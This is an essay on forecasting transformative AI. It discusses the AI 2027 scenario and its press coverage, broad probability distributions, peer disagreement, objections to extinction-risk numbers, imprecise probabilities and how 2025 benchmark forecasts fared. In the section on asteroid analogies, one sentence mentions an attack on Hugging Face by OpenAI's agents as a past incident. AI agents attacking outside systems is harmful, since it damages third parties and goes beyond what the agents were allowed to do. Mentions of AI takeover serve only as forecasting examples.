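The scenario *AI 2027* shows what can happen when the public hears a probability distribution as a single year. It appeared in April 2025 and describes in detail how AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues didn't think anyone had written a good scenario that played events all the way through.

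Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the *AI 2027* scenario was "just one of many possible futures". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander, who helped write the scenario, said that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a 20% chance of things going at least that fast.

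Much of the press lost this distinction. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column from the week of the launch, presented the plot as what Kokotajlo and Lifland were "predicting". In January 2026, after the group published a new model with later dates, several newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* told readers that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected later dates, but its headline suggested that a fixed date had been postponed.

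AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in this coverage. Some articles implied that the forecasters had been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Several compared the old mode with new medians, or with the new model's output, and treated the difference as a change of mind. Some also took the model's default output, which is based on Lifland's assumptions, to be Kokotajlo's view. The group's record of its median dates for AGI can be used to estimate how much the comparison exaggerates the change. The table treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the group does.

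| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Actual change | Change if measured from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2½ years | 3½ years |
| Lifland | 2031 | Start of 2035 | 3½ years | 7½ years |

Both men had changed their minds substantially, so the papers were reporting a real shift. The AI Futures Project also accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently. The year in the title added to the problem.

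*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, pointed out that the AI 2027 scenario was unrealistically smooth, because the most likely single story leaves out every event that is individually unlikely. Suppose ten different setbacks could each delay AI by a year, and each has an independent 10% chance of happening. The story with no setbacks has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰), while a story with one particular setback and no others has a chance of about 4%. The smooth story is therefore by far the most likely single story, but there is still a 65% chance that at least one setback happens. For this reason, the review put the median story around 2030 or 2031 and expected that people would look back on the scenario as too fast.

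Ord thinks that medians mislead people too. Almost anyone told that AI is "4 years" away will hear "between 3 and 5 years", although Kokotajlo meant that it could easily be one year or 25. If the median year passes without AI arriving, listeners will decide that the forecaster was wrong, and perhaps that everyone who worries about AI was too. A commenter on *Enough about AI timelines* says planners make a similar mistake when they organise their work around a median year instead of the whole distribution.

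Giving a single year as a forecast also hides agreement. Some people stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, and others that it will more probably take 10 to 20. They seem to disagree, but Ord observes that both statements are true on his own distribution.

### From dates to outcomes

Ord's essay is about dates, but his argument applies at least as strongly to whether AI turns out well, where experts disagree just as sharply and have less evidence. Amodei's 75–25 split between very good and very bad leaves out the outcomes in between. Erdil and Matthew Barnett objected to this kind of choice in their conversation for Epoch AI, where they set aside "utopia vs. doom" to discuss economic forces and many separate AI systems developing alongside society.

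Many possible futures fall between the best and worst outcomes. *AI 2027* itself describes one. If developers succeed in aligning AI, Alexander writes, power ends up by default with a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, who are too divided to be crushingly dictatorial. He calls this technofeudalism. In the same story, humanity starts to colonise space. Slow growth, with some jobs lost and some diseases cured, would also be a middling future.

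One way to build a broad distribution over outcomes is to start with a range of dates and consider how each would affect the outcome. The dates in this table are Ord's. The other figures are invented for illustration, on the assumption that people are more likely to avoid a catastrophe if they have longer to prepare.

| Transformative AI arrives | Chance | Good result | Middling result | Catastrophe |
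|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 20% | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| 2031–2038 | 30% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| After 2038 or never | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Overall | 100% | 39% | 43% | 18% |

Someone with these beliefs thinks a good future is more than twice as likely as a catastrophe, but still less likely than not. Calling her an optimist or a pessimist would leave out most of what she believes. Her arrival dates affect these odds less than one might expect. If she raised the chance of arrival by 2031 from 20% to 50% and shrank the other rows in proportion, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 18% to 24%, but the chance of a good future would fall only from 39% to 37.5%.

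Her distribution is broad, but it does not give every outcome equal odds. Equal odds would mean 33% for each of the three outcomes, and that figure depends on how she happens to divide the possibilities. If she split catastrophe into extinction, permanent dictatorship and the collapse of civilisation, equal odds across the five outcomes would raise the chance of catastrophe to 60% with no new evidence about AI.

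Giving every year equal odds is also a mistake. Someone who gave each of the next hundred years a 1% chance would have a median of 2076 and a 5% chance of transformative AI within five years. Ord's five-year estimate is 20%, four times as high, because he takes account of how fast AI is improving. He says a policymaker might sum up a distribution like his as having "no idea when it will happen", and he considers this a fairly good summary that understates how much information the distribution contains.

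### When a distribution is too broad

A forecaster can easily write down a wide interval without having thought about the question. Ord's interval would contain almost any date that a serious person has proposed, so the arrival of transformative AI is unlikely to prove him wrong. A broad forecast also does worse than a narrower one that turns out to be right. Suppose someone had spread 80% of her probability evenly over the years 2030 to 2034, and transformative AI arrived in 2032. She would have given that year 16% and Ord about 4%, so the result would favour her forecast over his by nearly 4 to 1.

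Ord's distribution may be wide partly because he defines its target loosely. His examples of dramatic change are AI that could take over if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A commenter on the Forethought essay argued that these could happen years apart and need separate distributions. Another replied that if AI had already done the last two, it would be doing AI research so fast that it would soon be able to take over. If the second commenter is right, the loose definition widens the distribution only a little. If the first is right, Ord could narrow his forecast by choosing one target, without learning anything new about AI.

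Ord wants to know the date by which work to make AI safe must have succeeded. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can know that they are inside the cloud, and later that they are above it, without knowing at which step they entered. This is a fair defence of a vague target while AGI is still far off, but Ord himself says it is a poor one once people are close.

A broad distribution based on analysis should come with reasons that others can check. Ord told Wiblin that nobody knows whether AI has one more layer of ability to master after today's benchmarks or ten. He also said that the recent leaps have come mainly in mathematics and programming, where a system can attempt a problem many times and check each answer. An AI learning to run a profitable café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. Researchers can test whether AI improves as quickly on tasks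 whose results are harder to check. If it does, Ord would have one fewer reason to expect a long wait.

People with broad distributions also have to update when evidence arrives. Suppose someone starts with Ord's 20% probability that transformative AI will arrive by 2031, and judges METR's report of doubled progress inside Anthropic to be three times as likely if it will as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, and her probability from 20% to 43%. Someone who stayed at 20% after hearing of the report would need to explain why she thought it so uninformative.

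Recent swings in opinion suggest that many forecasts were too narrow. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that he recorded a video on why so many experts had come to expect AGI later than they had a year before, and that they were changing their minds again by the time he published it. A forecaster who thinks the next year's news could easily move her median by five years should not report an interval only three years wide.

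### Whether to move toward people who disagree

Philosophers have argued for about twenty years over how to respond when an epistemic peer, someone equally able and equally informed, reaches a different conclusion. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends dividing a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43, and another, who has been equally reliable at this in the past, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers.

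Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a general version of this idea, the equal weight view. If you thought beforehand that you and a friend would be equally likely to be mistaken whenever you disagreed, the disagreement gives you no reason to favour your own view. This supports Ord, as long as people apply it to whole forecasts. Suppose one peer is sure of 2028–2032 and another of 2045–2055. Averaging their central dates gives 2040, which both think is wrong. Giving each forecast half the weight puts half the probability on each range.

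Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of some event. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, and her peer misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the view treats them as equally reasonable, even though only one of them reasoned well. Kelly thinks a reasonable belief depends on the evidence as well as on what peers make of it, so the person who reasoned well may stay closer to her first answer. On his view, someone could reasonably stay confident about AI despite disagreement, but the view is hard to apply because Yudkowsky and Amodei can each believe that they read the evidence correctly.

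The equal weight view also requires less compromise in complicated disputes than it seems to. Elga notes that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither side considers the other a good judge of the subject or has to count the other as a peer. AI forecasters are often in this position. For example, someone convinced that AI research will speed itself up enormously may think that anyone who doubts it has missed the most important fact in the field.

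Christensen holds that people who disagree should assess each other without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so a forecaster cannot dismiss a doubter just because her own argument implies the doubter is wrong. She can consider things like training, effort and past accuracy. By that standard, the camps look like peers, since they did about equally well on Epoch AI's questions about 2025. Their similar records support a broad distribution better than the mere fact that clever people disagree, though the questions covered only a year.

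Forecasters are peers only if they are equally informed. An Anthropic employee who has read the nonpublic parts of METR's report therefore has no reason to widen her forecast of the company's progress to match an outsider's. But her extra evidence, like Amodei's inside information, covers only part of the forecast, so she can reasonably keep a broad distribution over how quickly businesses will adopt AI and how well governments will control it.

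People who accept that they should defer to others may still not want to publish the resulting forecast. The first commenter to reply to Ord in the Forethought discussion expects AI soon. Deferring makes the commenter's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but the probabilities the commenter usually states in public are closer to those reached without deferring. The commenter does this to avoid a deference cascade, in which forecasters adjust toward each other's published numbers and then publish the adjusted ones. A reader who sees ten similar forecasts may then be looking at one or two original opinions.

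## The case against putting a number on it

Even a broad distribution needs some basis for its numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of human extinction caused by AI, so governments should not base policy on such estimates. They don't object to researchers making these estimates or to companies using them. They also think governments can use forecasts of AI milestones, such as results on realistic tests or effects on jobs.

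Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern is justification. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for evidence. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, because they can't ignore a restriction the way a bettor can ignore a tipster's odds. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would burden the people who use such models now to reduce a speculative future danger.

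A small change in the number can also change the policy. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, which would justify drastic action, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. If a government also counts everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny probability outweighs every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God.

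### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways: by counting past cases, by reasoning from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgment.

They think past cases can't support an estimate because none is similar enough to extinction by AI to serve as a reference class. A reader commenting at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, suggested using meetings between peoples with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. Those cases are some evidence about what happens once a separate and much stronger rival exists, but not about whether AI will become one, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

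A good theory can justify a probability when there are no past cases to count. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds, because he has worked out that the thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Real problems rarely allow such an exact calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think asteroid impacts come close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture. Together, the two results give the chance of an impact that large.

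Scientists can extend a curve fitted to small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, because large and small asteroids obey the same physical laws. AI has no equivalent curve. There have been a few small incidents since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and someone could try to plot their size against their frequency. But the solar system stays much the same from one century to the next, while AI systems, their numbers and the safeguards around them change every few months. A curve that fitted this year's incidents might not fit next year's.

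The remaining basis for a number is the forecasters' own judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so low that Narayanan and Kapoor could not tell it from zero on the graph. They also found few quantitative models among the reasons the forecasters gave. One forecast reasoned that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally kill everyone. Another idea was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust one person's over another's.

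When a risk is very small, the chance that a forecaster's model is wrong can matter more than the model's result. If she calculates a risk of one in a million, but sees a 5% chance that her model is badly mistaken and the risk is really 2%, her overall estimate is about 0.1%, a thousand times the model's figure. Almost all of that estimate comes from two guesses, the 5% and the 2%. Another commenter at AI Snake Oil adjusted his estimate in the other direction. He multiplied the probabilities of five steps to an AI takeover and got about 1%, then lowered this a hundredfold on general impressions, to perhaps 1 in 10,000, partly because the argument resembled the beliefs of doomsday cults.

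### Forecasters F and G

People might still trust a forecaster's judgment if she had a record of judging small risks well. Narayanan and Kapoor use their two imagined forecasters, F and G, to argue that no such record is possible.

Forecaster F always reports the true chance of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that it never goes below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events, whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the evaluator wants a 95% chance of seeing F score better.

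On events with a true chance above 1%, which are 99% of the total, neither forecaster has any advantage. On the rest, G's expected Brier score is worse by the square of her error, which is at most 0.01², or 0.0001. Averaged over all events, the gap comes to about 0.00000033. The score on a single event typically varies by about 0.2 because of luck. Luck averages out as forecasts accumulate, but only with the square root of their number. The number of forecasts needed from each forecaster is therefore

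N = 2 × 1.645² × (variance of one score) / (average gap)²

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence, and the 2 is there because both forecasters' averages are subject to luck.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap per event | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance of one score | 0.25 | 0.039 |
| Forecasts needed, different events | 2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
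| Forecasts needed, same events | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Forecasts needed, same events, all with a true chance below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures of a hundred million and a trillion are order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out the constants. Including the constants makes the first figure about 20 times larger and barely changes the second, so on their own assumptions they, if anything, understated the evaluator's difficulty.

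The assumption that matters most is that F and G answer different questions, because most of the luck in their scores then comes from events they forecast equally well. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on everything above 1%, that luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. If every question is about a rare event, roughly 1,000 forecasts are enough, because G's forecasts imply that about ten of those events should happen and only about five will.

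A forecaster who gives 1% to events whose true chance is one in a million is even easier to catch. If she forecasts 300 such events and none happens, that result had only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) according to her forecasts but was almost certain given the true odds. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable".

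But few forecasters have answered as many as 300 questions about rare events, and the questions that exist concern things like floods or bank failures. Someone could be excellent at those and still be wrong about AI. The problem of choosing a reference class therefore makes it as hard to test the forecaster as to estimate the risk. This objection holds up better than the one about the trillion forecasts.

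A stronger mathematical result applies to forecasts of a quantity, such as how many people AI accidents will kill in a year. A forecaster could take a distribution that makes huge disasters nearly impossible and mix in a tiny share, say one part in 10,000, of a distribution that makes them far more likely. Nearly all of her probability for the largest disasters would then come from that share. Yet her expected score would hardly change, and she could make the change as small as she liked by shrinking the share. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that every proper scoring rule has this weakness. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result and proposes checking separately whether forecasts of extreme values match the outcomes. That requires extreme outcomes, and for AI there are none.

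People sometimes judge forecasters instead by whether they predicted the disasters that happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains why this fails. A good forecaster gives most rare disasters a low probability, so she looks bad whenever one occurs, while someone who predicts disaster every day looks perfect. If AI causes a catastrophe, the people who were surest of it will look like the best forecasters, but that will be poor evidence that they were.

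Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates of extinction risk upward. They think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates of rare events so heavily. They add in a footnote that, more exactly, she does best by reporting the mean of her range. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 10%. The mean is 3.3%, more than 300 times the middle value. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value may be closer to what people mean by her belief. But a forecaster who reports 3.3% has not exaggerated, because a one-in-three chance of a 10% risk amounts to a 3.3% risk. Given her beliefs, 3.3 cents is also the fair price for a ticket that returns a dollar if the event happens.

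### Deciding without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting at AI Snake Oil, asked how they could know that. If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to show that restrictions would make things worse, to justify confidence that advanced AI will turn out well, or to support Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast that AI will be a normal technology.

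Narayanan and Kapoor don't examine how forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. This may settle who has to persuade whom before a law passes, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. Their principle about freedom can also support restrictions, because a company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone else to it, and many of those people could reasonably reject the company's belief that it is safe.

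One reader answered Narayanan and Kapoor's alien example with another, which he attributed to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, people receive a reliable message that aliens will arrive in 20 years, and know nothing else about them. They would have no past cases or theory to work from, but few would conclude that there was nothing to prepare for. Unlike theirs, this example includes evidence that aliens are coming, so the comparison with AI depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive.

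Another common reply is that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. Suppose a law would cost $100 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 trillion in damage (both figures are invented). The law pays for itself if

0.5 × p × $100 trillion > $100 billion

which is true when p is above 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the law is behaving as though the risk were lower than that.

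However, it may have rejected the law for another reason. A jury can acquit a man it thinks is 80% likely to be guilty, because it requires stronger proof to convict. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a government should likewise require strong proof before it restricts people. Calculating the implied probability is still useful for comparing decisions. If one ministry spends money as though the risk were above 1% while another turns down a cheap precaution that would be worth taking at 0.01%, somebody should ask why.

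Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, wrote the fullest reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that a probability is a clearer way to make them. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that work even if the risk is "negligible", but readers will interpret that word differently. She cites a study in which 23 NATO officers gave very different meanings to ordinary phrases about likelihood. She adds that if Narayanan and Kapoor believe restrictions would raise the risk, it is fair to ask by how much.

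A number also makes mistakes easier to find, as Hickman's own example shows. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs contradict each other, because a 1% chance of an attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk after it is 1 in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. The figures would be consistent if the attack raised the risk only tenfold, which is how Hickman describes the change. If the sceptic had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would make him "more concerned", nobody could have found the contradiction.

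Her best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade. Its forecasters gave a 34% chance four days later, 45% on 28 January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera ran headlines saying Russia probably or definitely would not invade. The forecasts were more useful than the headlines, but forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border, and the question was settled within three months. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this, since they think forecasting works in geopolitics.

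In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander similarly argues that percentages are clearer than words. People are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050 and "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but a percentage can distinguish the two. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, and he accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than probabilities about elections. They disagree about whether a loosely held number does more good than harm when a politician uses it.

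Another objection is that the question doesn't specify whether to assume people will act to prevent the harm. One commenter at AI Snake Oil noted that if engineers were certain to deflect a dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because people were prepared to act. Cancelling the preparations because of that number would be a mistake. Climate scientists avoid this problem by forecasting what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what users want improves both the product and its safety. Forecasters could reduce the problem by giving two probabilities, one for a world with a proposed law and one for a world without it. Lawmakers need to know the difference between the two, which almost no published estimates include.

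### A range in place of a single figure

Some philosophers accept that people need probabilities but deny that each one has to be a single number. Adam Elga disagrees with them, but he gives an example that makes their view attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? It seems odd to answer 54%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems to describe the evidence better.

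The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a belief held as a range of probabilities to a committee. Each member has an exact probability, and the person's belief is the whole set. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 20% means that the evidence rules out figures outside that range but does not favour any one figure inside it. This differs from Ord's broad distribution, which spreads probability over many dates but gives each date an exact probability.

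The best-known reason for using ranges comes from a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. A player chooses between bets on the color of one marble drawn from the urn, all of which pay the same prize.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
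| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. No exact probabilities can justify both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring I to II means r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r.

The choices make sense if the player uses a range of probabilities, because each time she takes the bet whose chances she knows. According to the encyclopedia, these preferences are common but not universal, and some experiments have found them rarer than people assume. Some economists instead explain the choices by saying that people suspect anyone offering a bet with hidden odds of having rigged it. That suspicion is often sensible, but if it explains the choices, we can learn little from the puzzle about a risk nobody has rigged.

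Ranges also show how much evidence is behind a forecast, separately from how likely the outcome is. Someone who has seen about 50 heads in 100 tosses of a coin should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows only that a different coin may be biased should arguably give 50% too. Defenders of ranges would give 50% for the first coin and 0 to 100% for the second. Alexander thinks 50% is right for both, because a probability describes how likely an outcome is, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

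An exact forecaster can also show the difference between the two coins by saying how far new evidence would move her estimates. If she started out thinking every possible bias equally likely, one more head would move her estimate for the well-tested coin from 50% to 50.5%, while a first head would move her estimate for the unknown coin from 50% to 67%. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe could say how far that figure would move if, for example, AI agents attacked another company. That would show readers how firm the 10% is, but it wouldn't give the player at Ellsberg's urn any reason to prefer the bets with known chances.

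Evidence changes a range by changing every figure in it. Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% to 20%, then learns something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds at both ends triple, so the low end rises to 3% and the high end to 43%, and the range widens. A range of 0 to 100% would never move, because no evidence can shift someone who starts out completely certain. A person who answers every question about AI with "anywhere from 0 to 100%" therefore can't learn from evidence.

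A range can still be enough to make a decision. The invented law above was worth its cost if the risk was over 0.2%, so every figure from 1% to 20% supports it. A programme with the same effect that cost $5 trillion would be worth it only if the risk was over 10%, so the range would not settle whether to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that the ends of the range are guesses too. If the low end were one in a million, the range would no longer support even the cheaper law.

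### Whether ranges lead to inconsistent choices

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would never use a range of probabilities. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Someone with an exact probability of rain will always take at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%.

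Now suppose her probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. A is a good bet at some figures in that range and a bad one at others, so it seems reasonable to refuse it. The same goes for B. If she is offered the bets one after the other, she can refuse each for a reason that seems sound, and give up a certain $5 that she knew about in advance.

Elga's puzzle works for any range of probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-caused failure of a national power grid at 1% to 20% might turn down insurance that costs $8 and pays $100 if it happens, because at 1% it would be a bad buy. A minute later she might refuse to sell the same insurance for $12, because at 20% it would be a bad sale. If she had done both, she would have made $4 whatever happened to the grid.

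Elga considers several repairs to her position and rejects each one. She could act on the midpoint of her range, but then she would treat 10% to 80% as exactly 45%, and the range would have no purpose. She could narrow her range whenever she made a choice, but Elga replies that she would then become more confident of rain because she had put on a poncho. Or she could plan to accept B if she refused A. He objects that if she cares only about money, B offers her the same thing whether or not she has already refused A, so refusing B can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other.

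Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of choices. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, agrees that an acceptable rule solves Elga's puzzle, but constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to solve. The dispute hasn't ended. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, reposted Elga's paper on an effective altruism forum in July and said he very much agreed with it.

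Elga's argument matters less for policy because it concerns perfectly rational people with unlimited computing power. He also allows that different people may reasonably hold different exact probabilities on the same evidence. A government can therefore publish a range of 1% to 20% as a report of what well-informed people believe, without claiming that an ideal reasoner would believe the whole range. It can still make the mistake Elga describes if separate departments use the range to turn down separate proposals. Officials who saw the two insurance offers side by side would take both, so a government using ranges should consider related proposals together.

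## How forecasts of AI have fared since 2025

Many people published numerical forecasts about AI despite these objections, and some of those made in 2025 can now be checked against results. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, did this in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. But LEAP's reports are public, so anyone can check most of his comparisons.

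### Tests of mathematics and programming

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's summer 2025 forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. The best score at the time was 19%. In November and December, the panel forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR.

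| Measure | Forecast for | Median forecasts | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | End of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | About 40% |
| FrontierMath | End of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | End of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | End of 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | End of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% |
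| METR task length | End of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The panel's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was slightly low. The median expert gave an even chance to a score between 23% and 41%, and the actual score was 40%. The forecast for the end of 2027 was much further off. The median expert gave only a one-in-four chance to a score above 70%, but AI reached 94% 15 months before then. That also exceeds the 93% that the median expert gave a one-in-four chance of being passed in the forecast for 2030.

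On this test, the panelists who expected fast progress were right. They said that a computer can check most answers in mathematics, which makes the subject easy to train on, and that the newest models could do better by spending longer on each problem. Those who expected slow progress said that good training data was scarce, that language models only reproduce patterns, or that AI companies had little reason to care about mathematics.

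Todd gives his own FrontierMath forecast as 32% for the end of 2026, which would make it one of the worst in his article, off by more than 60 points. But the panel was asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 32% was probably his forecast for 2025. If so, he was off by about 8 points.

His ranking of the groups is also less well supported than it sounds. Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters made similar predictions on FrontierMath, and that the superforecasters' median on METR's measure was slightly higher than the experts'. The public's predictions were the lowest on both. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, but there is little difference between them on these newer questions.

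The panel seems to have missed most badly on LiveCodeBench Pro, but the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out. In the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, and Todd reports a score of 53% by the end of that year. With 15 problems, 33% means five solved, 53% means eight, and the experts' 14% forecast for 2026 means about two.

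A model that solves a third of such problems in the long run would score from 20% to 47% on a set of 15 about five times out of six. The question also counts only the best model's score, so a lucky run by any of many models can raise the result. The experts' forecasts were too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

Todd writes that most people expected AI to reach 3 hours on METR's measure by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a narrower miss. On 8 May, while the institute's survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which beat the public's median forecast but not the experts' or the superforecasters'. Those forecasts seem likely to be exceeded too, because the record had doubled since the survey opened and needed to grow by only 13% in the remaining seven months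 to reach them. Todd's own forecast of 6 hours would require the record to double again.

A group with less expertise came closest on some of these tests. The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025, most of them young AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of the year, and Epoch AI reports a result of 40.7%. Their survey listed a score of 24% for OpenAI's o3 model as the starting point, while the LEAP question listed Epoch AI's own best measurement of 19%, which may partly explain why they came closer. They were also almost exactly right on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where they expected 88% and the best model got 81%. They were too low on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, where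 they expected 62% and the result was 82%, and on OSWorld, a set of simple computer-use tasks, where they expected 60% and the result was 73%. Results beat their median forecast on four of the five tests, though only just on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, so even a group that mostly expected human-level AI soon underestimated progress more often than it overestimated it.

### Revenue and the use of AI at work

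AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone expected. Forecasters usually predict annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it passed $100 billion in July.

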